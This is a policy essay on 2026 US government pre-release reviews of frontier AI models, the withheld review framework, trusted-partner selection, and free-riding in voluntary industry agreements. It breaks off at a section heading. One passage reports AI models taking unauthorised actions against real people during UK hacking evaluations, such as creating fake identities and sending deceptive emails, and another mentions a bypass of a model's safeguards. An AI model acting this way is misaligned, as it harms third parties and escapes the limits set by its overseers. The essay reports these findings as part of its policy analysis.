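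OpenAI began a limited preview for about 20 companies on 26 June. Its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, said it had "shared" the participants with the government. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a memo to staff that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026). The announcement therefore made the government's role sound smaller than it was, because a company that only shares a list can still choose its own customers.

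OpenAI objected mildly, writing that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because the process kept good tools from the people who needed them, including network defenders. It cooperated because it thought this was the best route to a broad release within weeks. The administration cleared that release on 8 July, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 the next day.

### How the two cases compare

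| | Anthropic: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal instrument | Binding export-control order from the Commerce Department | Request from two White House offices |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Stated reason | National security; officials later pointed to a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards | Security testing while the review framework was unfinished |
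| Length | 19 days for Fable 5; 14 days before Mythos 5 began to return | 13 days from limited preview to general release |
| Who kept access | No customers at first; selected US organisations had Mythos 5 from 26 June | About 20 approved companies |
| Known conditions for release | Proactive work on security risks; Anthropic also added a classifier and promised more access, staff and computing power | Further testing; no published conditions |

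The two periods were similar in length but affected customers differently. OpenAI's customers waited two weeks for a product they had never had, while Anthropic's customers lost one they were already using, without warning, and some had presumably begun to build on it.

Timing explains part of the difference. Officials can ask a company to delay a launch only before it happens, and an official who thought Fable 5 was dangerous on 12 June had good reason to want it withdrawn that evening. But officials could still have asked Anthropic to withdraw it. Neither of the company's statements mentions such a request. Anthropic had been working with the government for weeks, so it would probably at least have listened.

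The models also differed, and going by the companies' descriptions, Mythos 5 deserved stricter handling. Anthropic described it as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI reported that Sol, the strongest of the three versions of GPT-5.6, had found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack in Chromium and Firefox, but had not built a complete working attack on its own.

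British tests in July point to the same conclusion. Nolan reports that UK AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during hacking evaluations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions included creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sending deceptive emails. The gap between the models is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours and the testers had turned off key safeguards. The tests also took place too late to influence decisions in June.

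The treatment of Fable 5 is harder to explain. Fable 5 was the version with safeguards, and if Anthropic's tests are right, the bypass that worried officials produced nothing that GPT-5.5 could not do. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout. Officials may have feared that a narrow bypass was the first sign of a broader one, which would have given the public all of Mythos 5's capabilities. That would be a good reason to treat Fable 5 differently from GPT-5.5, which had no comparable capabilities to unlock. Anthropic said that no tester had yet found a broader bypass.

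Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that some people wondered whether the Pentagon feud had played a part, which allies of the administration denied. Some evidence supports the denial. A different department issued the order and lifted the controls within three weeks, and an administration source told Axios that the company "has worked positively with the government" (*Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon*, 2026). However, a judge has since found that another part of the administration did retaliate against Anthropic.

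The differences in timing and capability seem to justify a firmer response to Anthropic. But they don't justify giving the company no reasons, or show that officials would have treated OpenAI the same way in its place. To judge whether they would have, an outsider would need the government's assessment of Amazon's report, any results from trying the same technique on GPT-5.6, and whatever OpenAI agreed to before 8 July, none of which is public.

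### The August framework

The president's June order told officials to set up a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, which could have replaced this improvisation with rules. On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework on time but would not release it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order lets officials classify the hacking benchmarks and the threshold for coverage, but it does not classify the framework itself. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," an official told Axios.

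Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes from anonymous people briefed on the White House meetings of 4 August. They told Axios (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026) that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Various officials will take part in each review, so a developer cannot work out what these terms mean by studying how one office applies them.

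The framework also excludes open models, according to the same sources. If so, two models equally capable of hacking are treated differently depending on whether their developers publish the weights. Nolan found disagreement about who gains. Developers of open models avoid a possible month's delay, which could help them catch up with the leaders, but some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

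Under another reported term, the model would stay in a high-security environment during the review, with detailed logs of who used it, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan reads this as a limit on the developer's own staff. A company that uses its newest model to write code and run experiments would then have to do some of that work without it for up to 30 days, while a company that relies less on its own models would be affected much less. The written text might be much less strict, or might apply to government employees instead, but a developer that has not seen it cannot check.

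The attempts to obtain the text went as follows:

- On 7 August the Protect Democracy Project requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, and on 1 September it sued. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explained that the group also wanted the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme.
- In early September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, as Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*.
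- By 15 September the government had produced 132 pages. They revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In a court filing that day, the group narrowed its request to four kinds of record.
- On 30 October ONCD replied for itself and three other agencies. It had found 30 relevant records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page.

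Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of withheld records that came with the reply. The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. The government pointed to a seven-page draft executive order of 24 May for the framework's legal authority, but withheld the draft as privileged. The other 28 records concern trusted partners. Protect Democracy had also asked for the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse, but the index lists no records matching that request.

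ONCD withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, which covers properly classified information, and warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage". In August, however, an official defended keeping the framework private even though it was unclassified. The official may have spoken imprecisely, or somebody may have classified the document later. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions.

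For the framework, ONCD also cited a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. Finally, it claimed an exemption that covers internal deliberation, presidential communications and legal advice. That exemption makes sense for drafts and memos, but is less convincing for a text that the White House had called complete and that officials had gone over with several competing companies.

In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the public still did not know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. That last uncertainty had already caused trouble for Britain in September, when UK AISI lost early access to new models.

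### Who becomes a trusted partner

The choice of trusted partners, who may use a new model before its general release, affects many more companies than the choice of which developers to review, but it has received less attention.

Until June, developers decided which firms got early access. Anthropic had let about 200 firms into Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft. After the June interventions, government officials had to approve the firms. A business is normally free to decide which customers get its product first, but a government that gives out commercial advantages should have to explain its choices.

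By early August, roughly 100 organisations had access, with no published criteria, according to De Mooy. Most were presumably using Mythos 5, since GPT-5.6 was on general sale by then.

The index of withheld records gives the best available account of how partners are selected. Between 25 June and 17 September, officials sent AI developers 27 emails and one letter identifying partners they had cleared for early access to a covered model. The partners' names came from confidential customer lists submitted to ONCD, so it appears that developers propose customers and the government decides which of them get early access.

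An organisation therefore probably has to be a developer's customer already to get early access. A small hospital group or a university laboratory might make excellent use of it but has no obvious place to apply. De Mooy warns that researchers, smaller firms and civil-society groups will never have the standing to negotiate. Any bias in how officials choose developers also extends to customers, because there is no list for customers of a developer that officials never invited.

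Suppose two companies, Alder Security and Birch Security, both search banks' software for flaws. Alder is among the 20 companies in the GPT-5.6 preview and Birch is not. For 13 days, Alder can offer banks a better search than Birch can. It also learns how to use the model, finds flaws in its own products before anyone else can, and tells clients that the government has approved it as a partner. Birch gets the model on 9 July, but by then some of the banks have signed contracts with Alder. Birch can't appeal, because nobody has told it that it was considered or why it wasn't chosen.

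A thirteen-day head start matters more than it used to. Anthropic has publicised a test in which the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to overhaul 50 million lines of code in one day, work that would have taken its engineers more than two months. Anthropic chose this example to promote its product, and it is probably not typical. But even a much smaller gain would be useful to a company that had it two weeks before a competitor.

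*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that being named a trusted partner may be commercially valuable in itself, which would add to the advantage. Some partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, also build models that compete with the developer's. Membership of Project Glasswing gave them an early look at one of the best models in the world, while smaller developers outside the programme had to wait.

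In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, technology policy specialist Adam Conner writes that the administration could, for example, secretly approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. The excluded committee would have no way to find out. There is no evidence that the administration has done anything like this.

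The government could publish its criteria for choosing partners, the number of partners in each industry, and an address for applications without naming any partner. Keeping the names secret is reasonable, because customer lists are commercially sensitive and a list of everyone who holds a powerful hacking model would be useful to a thief. Neither reason applies to the criteria. If the government has no written criteria, that would also be worth knowing.

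### Is the American system voluntary?

No law requires a developer to take part in the framework, so by the usual legal test it is voluntary. Conner argues that it has nevertheless become a licensing system in practice. The government determines the standards a model must meet, who gets early access to it, and when it can be released to the public. Conner accepts that no single step amounts to a licence but thinks the steps together do.

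Critics outside the left also make this complaint. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". A company applying for an ordinary licence can at least read the requirements, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements for this one.

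Lutnick's own words support the critics. When Fable 5 returned, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic had also briefly needed an actual licence to export the models. In a letter of 30 June, Lutnick told the company that a licence was "no longer required", as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

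Defenders of the system can point to the executive order, which disclaims any power to create a mandatory licence. Conner sees the export controls of 12 June as a stark contradiction of that promise. Strictly, they did not contradict it, because the disclaimer limits what officials can do under one section of the order, and the Commerce Department relied on separate export-control powers. But a company deciding whether to cooperate cares about what the government can do to it under any law, so the disclaimer is less reassuring than it first seems.

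The better defence is that officials had to act quickly. Will Loucks, an intelligence official at ONCD, said in July that attackers were moving faster through every stage of an operation, from finding a flaw to controlling a network. Jordan Rae Kelly, who worked on cyber policy in Trump's first White House, told CyberScoop that older procedures, in which officials could take weeks to consider a single vulnerability, no longer work when attackers exploit flaws within minutes. In June nobody had tested rules for a model like Mythos 5, and a serious attack might have happened while officials waited for them.

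Michael Daniel, a cyber adviser to President Obama, doubts that the restrictions delayed adversaries for long. UK AISI estimates that open and foreign models are four to seven months behind the American frontier, and Daniel was not sure that so short a delay justified the burden on law-abiding defenders. Still, a few months could be enough for banks and power companies to repair their worst weaknesses, if they are among the organisations with access.

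Urgency is also a reason to judge each case separately, because the next model may fall outside a precise published rule or make it obsolete. Kelly thought that the administration had not been clear, but that this was "a place where clarity is really hard to achieve". That is a fair excuse for the confusion of June, but a weaker one for August, when the administration had a written framework and chose to show it only to selected companies.

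The companies also consented. OpenAI agreed to the limited preview, and Anthropic offered more cooperation than any public document required. Both had reasons besides fear to cooperate, because government testers can help find weaknesses. Anthropic also believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a transparent process set out in law. De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable in principle, and Conner concedes the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

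The value of this consent depends on what would have happened if a company had refused. Less than two weeks after the government forced Altman's main competitor to switch off its best model, he told staff that a limited release was the best path to a wide one, according to The Information. RUSI observes that a company already labelled a supply chain risk has little leverage to refuse a request. It also warns that without a common standard, each developer has to bargain alone and the burden falls unevenly across firms.

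The best evidence that reviews are voluntary would be a leading developer that declined one, released its model and suffered no consequences, but there is no public example. Anthropic's case doesn't quite show that refusing has consequences, because the company had not refused a review of Fable 5. Anthropic's cooperation before the launch did not protect it afterwards, which may worry developers more than a penalty for refusing would.

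"A licence in practice" therefore seems a fair description of what the leading closed-model developers faced in June and July. It fits other developers less well, because the framework reportedly leaves out open models and the reviewers will probably never contact many companies with less advanced systems. Whether it still fits the leading developers depends partly on what happens under the terms in the seven withheld pages when a review runs over.

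De Mooy proposes that when the time limit expires, the developer may release the model unless the government names a specific legal power to stop it and states its grounds. Officials could still act quickly against a dangerous model, as they did on 12 June, but they would have to give the developer reasons it could challenge. A company in OpenAI's position would also know, on the day it handed over a model, the longest it might have to wait.

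## Why developers sign, stay out or fall short

Even when a government offers every developer the same terms, only a few may take on the obligations. If testing three companies' models is enough to avert a strict law, the companies that refused testing avoid it too, without doing anything in return. Economists call this free-riding and have studied it since the 1990s in voluntary agreements on pollution, where governments offered industries much the same bargain they now offer AI developers.

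### The law in the background

A company rarely takes on a costly duty unless refusing might cost it more. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) modelled a regulator that offers a polluter an agreement while a law remains possible. They found that with only one polluter, there is always an agreement that would benefit both sides, and the polluter generally agrees to clean up more when the law is more probable. If the law is probable enough, the polluter may agree to the ideal amount of cleanup.

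If everyone expects the legislature to do nothing, even an excellent negotiator will get only promises that require little of the company, so a weak agreement doesn't always mean the negotiating was poor.

Segerson and Miceli found that free-riding can make an agreement less likely when there are several polluters. In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson (2003) examined this problem further, using a model in which the regulator limits an industry's total emissions and threatens to tax every firm if the industry exceeds the limit. Any firm can join the voluntary scheme, and those that join share the necessary cuts equally.

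The paper's simplest example has two identical firms, each of which emits 10 units and earns $100. The regulator wants to reduce the total from 20 units to 16. A tax of $4 a unit would make each firm cut its emissions to 8 and leave it with $64. If both firms join the scheme, each cuts to 8 and earns $96, because it pays no tax. If only one joins, it has to cut to 6 because the other still emits 10. The firm that joins then earns $84, while the other still earns $100.

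Each firm would rather let the other do the cutting. But a firm that does all of it still earns $84, which is better than $64, so it carries on. The regulator gets its 16 units, and one firm bears the whole cost. This split is also wasteful, because each further unit costs more to cut than the last. The firms earn $184 between them, whereas they would have earned $192 before tax if each had cut two units.

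Dawson and Segerson prove a similar result for any number of identical firms. An industry can always meet the target voluntarily, but the only stable agreement is one with the smallest number of members that makes joining worthwhile. Unless that number is the whole industry, the remaining firms free-ride and earn more than the ones that joined. A regulator that checks only total emissions would miss this, because the industry still meets the target.

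*The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets* models industries with only a few competitors. In the model, if everybody shares an agreement's benefits equally, no agreement forms unless the regulator sets a target for the whole industry. NIST has not announced how many developers would have to accept testing to make a law unnecessary, so a developer can't tell whether its own decision makes any difference.

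### Five developers and one review

Suppose that five equally capable developers can each join a government review of new models. Joining costs a developer $30 million in staff time and lost sales. If at least three join, the government passes no law. If fewer than three join, it passes a law that costs each of the five $50 million, on top of the $30 million already spent by any developer that joined.

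| Number that join | Cost to each that joins | Cost to each that stays out | Would any developer change its decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50 | No. Joining alone would cost it 80 |
| 1 | 80 | 50 | Yes. The one that joined would leave and pay 50 |
| 2 | 80 | 50 | Yes. One that joined would leave, or a third would join and pay 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | No |
| 4 | 30 | 0 | Yes. Any that joined could leave and pay nothing |
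| 5 | 30 | – | Yes. Any of them could leave and pay nothing |

An outcome is stable if no developer could do better by changing only its own decision. The outcome in which three developers join is stable. If one of the three left, the law would follow and that developer would pay 50 instead of 30. The two that stayed out pay nothing, so they have no reason to join and pay 30. The government made all five the same offer, yet three bear the entire burden. Nothing in the example determines which three join. They might be the ones that care most about safety, or the ones that responded to the government first.

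The outcome in which no developer joins is also stable. Every developer then pays 50. If three joined, all five would be better off, including those three, but no developer can bring that about alone. Somebody has to get three of them to join together, which is a good reason for officials to call developers privately before announcing a scheme.

The government could instead say it will pass the law unless all five developers join. No developer could then free-ride on the other four, because refusing would trigger the law and cost it 50 instead of 30. All five would pay 30, and the government would see five models instead of three.

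The weakness of this rule is that one refusal sinks the agreement. Suppose the fifth developer is based abroad and the law would cost it only 20. It refuses because signing would cost it 30, and the law then costs the other four 50 each, however willing they were to sign. Alternatively, it might offer to sign in return for a lighter review. The others would each save 20 by keeping it in, so they would probably urge the government to accept. If the government did, a rule meant to make burdens equal would have produced a special deal. Requiring four developers instead of five would let the agreement survive one refusal, but would also allow one free-rider.

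So far we have assumed that the law is certain to follow if too few developers join. Now suppose that it follows only with probability *p*. Two developers have joined, and a third's choice will determine whether enough do. Joining costs it 30. Refusing costs it 50 if the law passes and nothing if it doesn't, or 50*p* on average. A developer that cares only about average cost will join only if 50*p* is at least 30, so *p* must be at least 0.6. If *p* is 0.5, refusing costs only 25 on average, so the developer refuses and the review collapses.

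The 0.6 threshold is the cost of joining divided by the cost of the law. A government that can't make a law more likely can therefore lower the cost of joining by changing its review. If faster testing cut that cost from 30 to 15, a probability of 0.3 would be enough, without the need to win a vote in Congress.

A threat also works only if joining offers some protection from it. Suppose a developer has an 80% chance of a costly restriction if it refuses the review and a 30% chance even if it joins. If the restriction would cost it 50, joining saves it 25 on average. Joining costs 30, so it refuses. The export-control order of June 2026 may have discouraged joining in this way, because it made government action more believable but applied to a company that had cooperated.

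### What the example leaves out

Real developers differ in size. A large one usually has more to lose from a strict law or an industry-wide scandal, so it may join even if the others don't, and the smaller ones can free-ride on it. That may be fair, because a review that Google could easily afford could ruin a start-up. A small company that refuses may be avoiding that hardship rather than taking advantage of anyone.

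The example also leaves out reputation. If joining earned a developer goodwill worth 10, its net cost would fall to 20 and a probability of 0.4 would be enough. If the goodwill were worth more than 30, the developer would join without any threat. Goodwill may explain OpenAI and Anthropic's early agreements better than fear of a law does, since both companies got favourable publicity and no federal law looked close. But signing sets a developer apart less as more of its competitors sign, so the fourth and fifth developers may gain much less than the first.

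A foreign developer beyond the law's reach pays neither the 30 nor the 50, and it may take customers from companies waiting for their reviews to finish. The cost of joining therefore rises with the number of capable rivals outside the scheme. Those rivals may also make legislators reluctant to burden domestic companies, which lowers *p*.

Finally, a company can sign an agreement and then do very little, a possibility the example leaves out. Older industries provide better evidence of this than AI does, because some of their agreements ran for a decade or more and researchers could measure the results.

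### Toxic chemicals

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began writing to chief executives, asking them to release less of 17 toxic chemicals. It called the scheme the 33/50 Program after its targets of cutting national releases by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. The EPA started with the 600 companies that released the most and eventually invited about 8,100. Roughly 1,300 joined, only about one in six, but they had produced more than 60% of the 1988 emissions. No company had to accept a numerical target of its own, and the EPA did not penalise those that refused or dropped out. It gave participants certificates and mentioned them in its reports.

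The EPA announced that the country had reached the 50% target a year early. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, doubted that the programme was responsible. They studied 2,034 plants belonging to 197 publicly owned companies that had joined the programme. Plants that had made their own commitments to the EPA did not reduce their emissions any more than comparable plants that hadn't. The EPA counted a company as a participant even if only one of its plants took part, so plants could free-ride on others with the same owner.

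This comparison can't show whether joining made a company as a whole cleaner, because every company in the sample had joined. Researchers disagree about whether voluntary programmes work. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite work by Khanna and Damon as evidence that they can be quite effective, alongside several studies that found no effect or a harmful one. But the episode is a good reason not to credit an AI pledge with safety improvements that developers would have made without signing it.

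The EPA also promised that the programme would be "enforcement neutral", meaning it would neither scrutinise companies more for staying out nor relax enforcement for those that joined (Innes and Sam 2008). A later EPA scheme, Performance Track, rewarded participants with less frequent reporting and quicker reviews of some permits. Neutrality is fairer to a company that has good reasons to refuse, but it removes one of the main reasons to join, so governments will probably have to trade some fairness for participation or the reverse.

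The chemical industry had meanwhile started its own scheme. Its reputation had collapsed in the 1980s, particularly after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In October 1989 the main American trade association made a programme called Responsible Care compulsory for its members. The programme contained more than 100 management practices but no required level of emissions. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress each year, no outside check was required, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

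King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the programme on data from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with the level expected for a plant of that size and type. Large firms, well-known firms and firms that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to belong. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members.

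The last result was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between firms. But few firms joined or left after 1990, so this stricter test relied on few cases. Either way, they found no sign that membership helped. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so members could easily have cited their own share of that fall as proof that the programme worked.

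Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a harsher conclusion using data from 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. On average, plants whose owners took part in the programme released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants whose owners did not. Their statistical methods were designed to separate the programme's effect from differences between the firms that joined and those that did not.

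The same two researchers also found strong evidence that the programme reduced accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that taking part prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A different method gave a smaller fall, of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Responsible Care may have worked better on accidents than on pollution because an explosion damages the company's own plant and gets into the news, while a slow leak of solvent mostly harms other people. If AI developers behave similarly, they will work harder to prevent the theft of their models than to prevent harm to strangers.

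King and Lenox contrast the chemical programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's safety body, which seems to have been much more successful. The institute had the backing of a government regulator and twice passed its assessments to that regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties administered by "informed outsiders". The auditors promised under the September 2026 accord may become well informed, but they will be paid by the companies and will have no penalties to impose.

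### European cars

The European carmakers' agreement is closer to the five-developer example because it set a collective target and a law eventually followed. In March 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA), whose members included BMW, Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen, promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of its members' new cars from 186 grams per kilometre in 1995 to 140 by 2008. Japanese and Korean manufacturers made similar promises for 2009, according to DieselNet's *EU*. Each target applied to an association's combined sales, not to any single company.

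By 2006 European carmakers were far behind. Transport & Environment's *Reducing CO2 emissions from new cars* (2007) calculated that ACEA's average emissions had fallen by only 0.2% that year, when the industry needed cuts of 5–6% a year to reach its target. Transport & Environment is a campaign group that wanted a strict law, but it used the European Commission's database, and the final figures confirmed that ACEA would miss the target.

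The group also claimed that three-quarters of the 20 major brands were improving too slowly, Just Auto reported. ACEA's communications director, Sigrid de Vries, stressed that the commitment was an industry-wide average. She was right about the wording, which made free-riding possible because a brand that did nothing broke no promise of its own.

According to a European Parliament summary, the Commission decided in 2007 that the voluntary agreement had not succeeded and that it had to legislate. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set a mandatory average of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre for new cars. The law applied to brands that had been improving quickly as well as to those that hadn't.

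The European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach to reduce CO2* (2010) gives the final results. ACEA reached 152.3 grams in 2008, about 12 grams over its target. The Japanese and Korean associations came very close to theirs in 2009, at 142.6 and 141.8 grams.

Emissions fell faster once legislation was expected. Average CO2 emissions from new cars in the EU fell by less than 2 grams per kilometre a year between 2000 and 2007, then by about 5 grams in 2008 and 8 in 2009. Segerson and Miceli's model predicts this pattern, and the Commission thought the new rules might have encouraged manufacturers to prepare early. But the financial crisis also changed what people bought, and several governments were paying drivers to scrap old cars, so the faster decline can't all be attributed to the law.

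The carmakers did not lose much by failing, either. The new limit came fully into force only in 2015, seven years after ACEA's deadline. In the five-developer example, a law that costs 50 is a much weaker threat if it arrives in seven years than if it arrives next month. AI companies, which release new models every few months, have even less reason to fear a distant law.

### How AI companies have kept the White House commitments

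The studies of chemical companies were possible because American law required plants to report their toxic emissions every year. Nobody has comparable figures for AI companies' conduct, so researchers have mostly relied on what the companies choose to publish.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies that signed the Biden administration's commitments in 2023 and 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on about 76% of the 480 judgements, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

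OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before evidence collection ended. The average score was 53%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it. Their average score was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give an average of 22.9%, but the individual scores they report fit the lower figure.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because of their 2024 testing agreements. The public record on this point matches the five-developer example quite well, since two companies did something that fourteen others had also promised to do.

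The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, while the eight that signed that September scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were closer to the commitments, which would not be surprising, since those companies had helped word them. A high score therefore doesn't show that a company changed anything after signing. Vidovic and Khanna had the same difficulty with the 33/50 Program.

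The same commitment can require a great deal of one signatory and nothing of another. Some low scores reflect a poor fit between the commitment and the company. For example, protecting model weights is an odd commitment for a company that hardly develops models. Other companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images even though they made none.

The wording also differed slightly. In September the White House changed the July threshold from models more powerful than any then released to models more powerful than the company's own best. If the first seven companies kept the original wording, Amazon could have released a mediocre model without taking on any duties, while Cohere would have had duties for a similar model if it was Cohere's best so far.

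### What companies promise in their safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve Seoul signatories that had published the safety framework they promised, and listed six that had not. Those six got the publicity of signing and have so far avoided even the work of writing a document.

The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs itself. Vague wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher gave each initial score, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

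Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. Eight companies appear in both studies:

| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google (Google DeepMind) | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
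| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the second study used a much harder test. But the order is similar, with OpenAI and Anthropic at the top of both and Cohere at the bottom. This makes it less likely that either ranking is due only to the questions asked.

These low scores partly reflect the choice of standard, since aviation has had decades to develop its safety rules. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median. Companies could evidently promise much more than they do by adopting practices already in use.

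The weakest areas included finding risks that nobody has yet thought of, where no company scored above 10%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Some had also weakened their commitments when they revised their frameworks, without clearly explaining why.

Several frameworks measure a model's risk against what competitors have already released. This makes sense up to a point, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already available. But if every company does this, the least careful developer can lower the standard for all of them. The free-rider in the five-developer example only avoids its share of the work, whereas here it would also allow the others to do less.

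### Do the scores measure conduct?

The obvious objection to both studies is that they reward companies for publishing. A developer with excellent security that discloses little would score worse than one with mediocre security that discloses more. Wang and colleagues accept that only one of the eight White House commitments required companies to report publicly, and that describing how a company protects its model weights could help someone steal them. Some of the eleven zeros may therefore belong to companies with strong security.

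The objection is weaker than it seems, because at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the three questions on weight security. Others could presumably publish as much without helping anyone to break in. Large companies also publish more, which is one reason Stelling and colleagues looked only at frameworks, not at research papers or other documents.

Published promises can also make a company look better than it is. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. An earlier draft of the framework set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's limits on hacking, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. A study that scored only the final text would miss this, though Stelling and colleagues noticed and described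 it.

Their judgements also depend on what they chose to measure. They put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21% against 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a project that considers a wider range of conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether G42 deserved its rank.

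Both sets of scores are becoming outdated. Wang and colleagues' evidence stops at the end of 2024. Stelling and colleagues updated their assessment in early 2026, but they scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. It is too early to score the September accord because its first deadlines have not passed.

Better enforcement may not lead developers to make stronger promises. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be liable for up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Suppose that Larch promises to test every new model for four weeks, while Rowan writes that it "may consider" testing where appropriate. If both test for two weeks, Larch risks a fine for breaking its framework and Rowan does not. Larch's lawyers will probably advise it to promise less in next year's version.

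## What the law requires when a government chooses partners

Suppose CAISI signs a testing agreement with Larch and turns Rowan down, or tests both companies' models but holds Rowan's for twice as long. Rowan's lawyers could draw on half a dozen areas of law, but legislatures and courts developed most of them for governments that give out money, jobs or licences. An unpaid testing agreement involves none of these, so Rowan would probably lose. Its chances improve if it can show that officials were punishing it for something it said, or if the agreement leads to a purchase or a subsidy.

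### The American statute on research agreements

The closest thing American law has to a rule for choosing unpaid partners is section 3710a of Title 15 of the US Code, which lets federal laboratories sign cooperative research and development agreements. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and services but not money, an arrangement that fits model testing quite well. When choosing partners, the laboratory's director must give "special consideration" to small businesses and prefer businesses located in the United States that agree to do most of the manufacturing of any resulting inventions there. If a company or government from another country controls the applicant, the director may consider whether that country lets Americans make similar agreements.

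The manufacturing preference has little to do with testing a model. Special consideration could help a start-up, but CAISI could probably satisfy that requirement by reading the application carefully, even if it then turned the start-up down. A court might at least hear the rejected start-up's complaint. In 1993 a federal appeals court ruled that Chem Service, a small supplier of chemical standards, had standing to challenge the Environmental Protection Agency's research agreements with its competitors.

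Rowan would first have to find out whether the statute applies. NIST used this kind of agreement for its 2024 consortium and for OpenMined, but it named no statute when it announced the May 2026 testing deals. Microsoft calls its part "cooperative research", but may not mean the term in its legal sense. NIST can also make research arrangements under a general power that doesn't include these preferences. A start-up's only statutory advantage may therefore depend on how NIST labelled an agreement that the start-up can't read.

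### Review of arbitrary decisions

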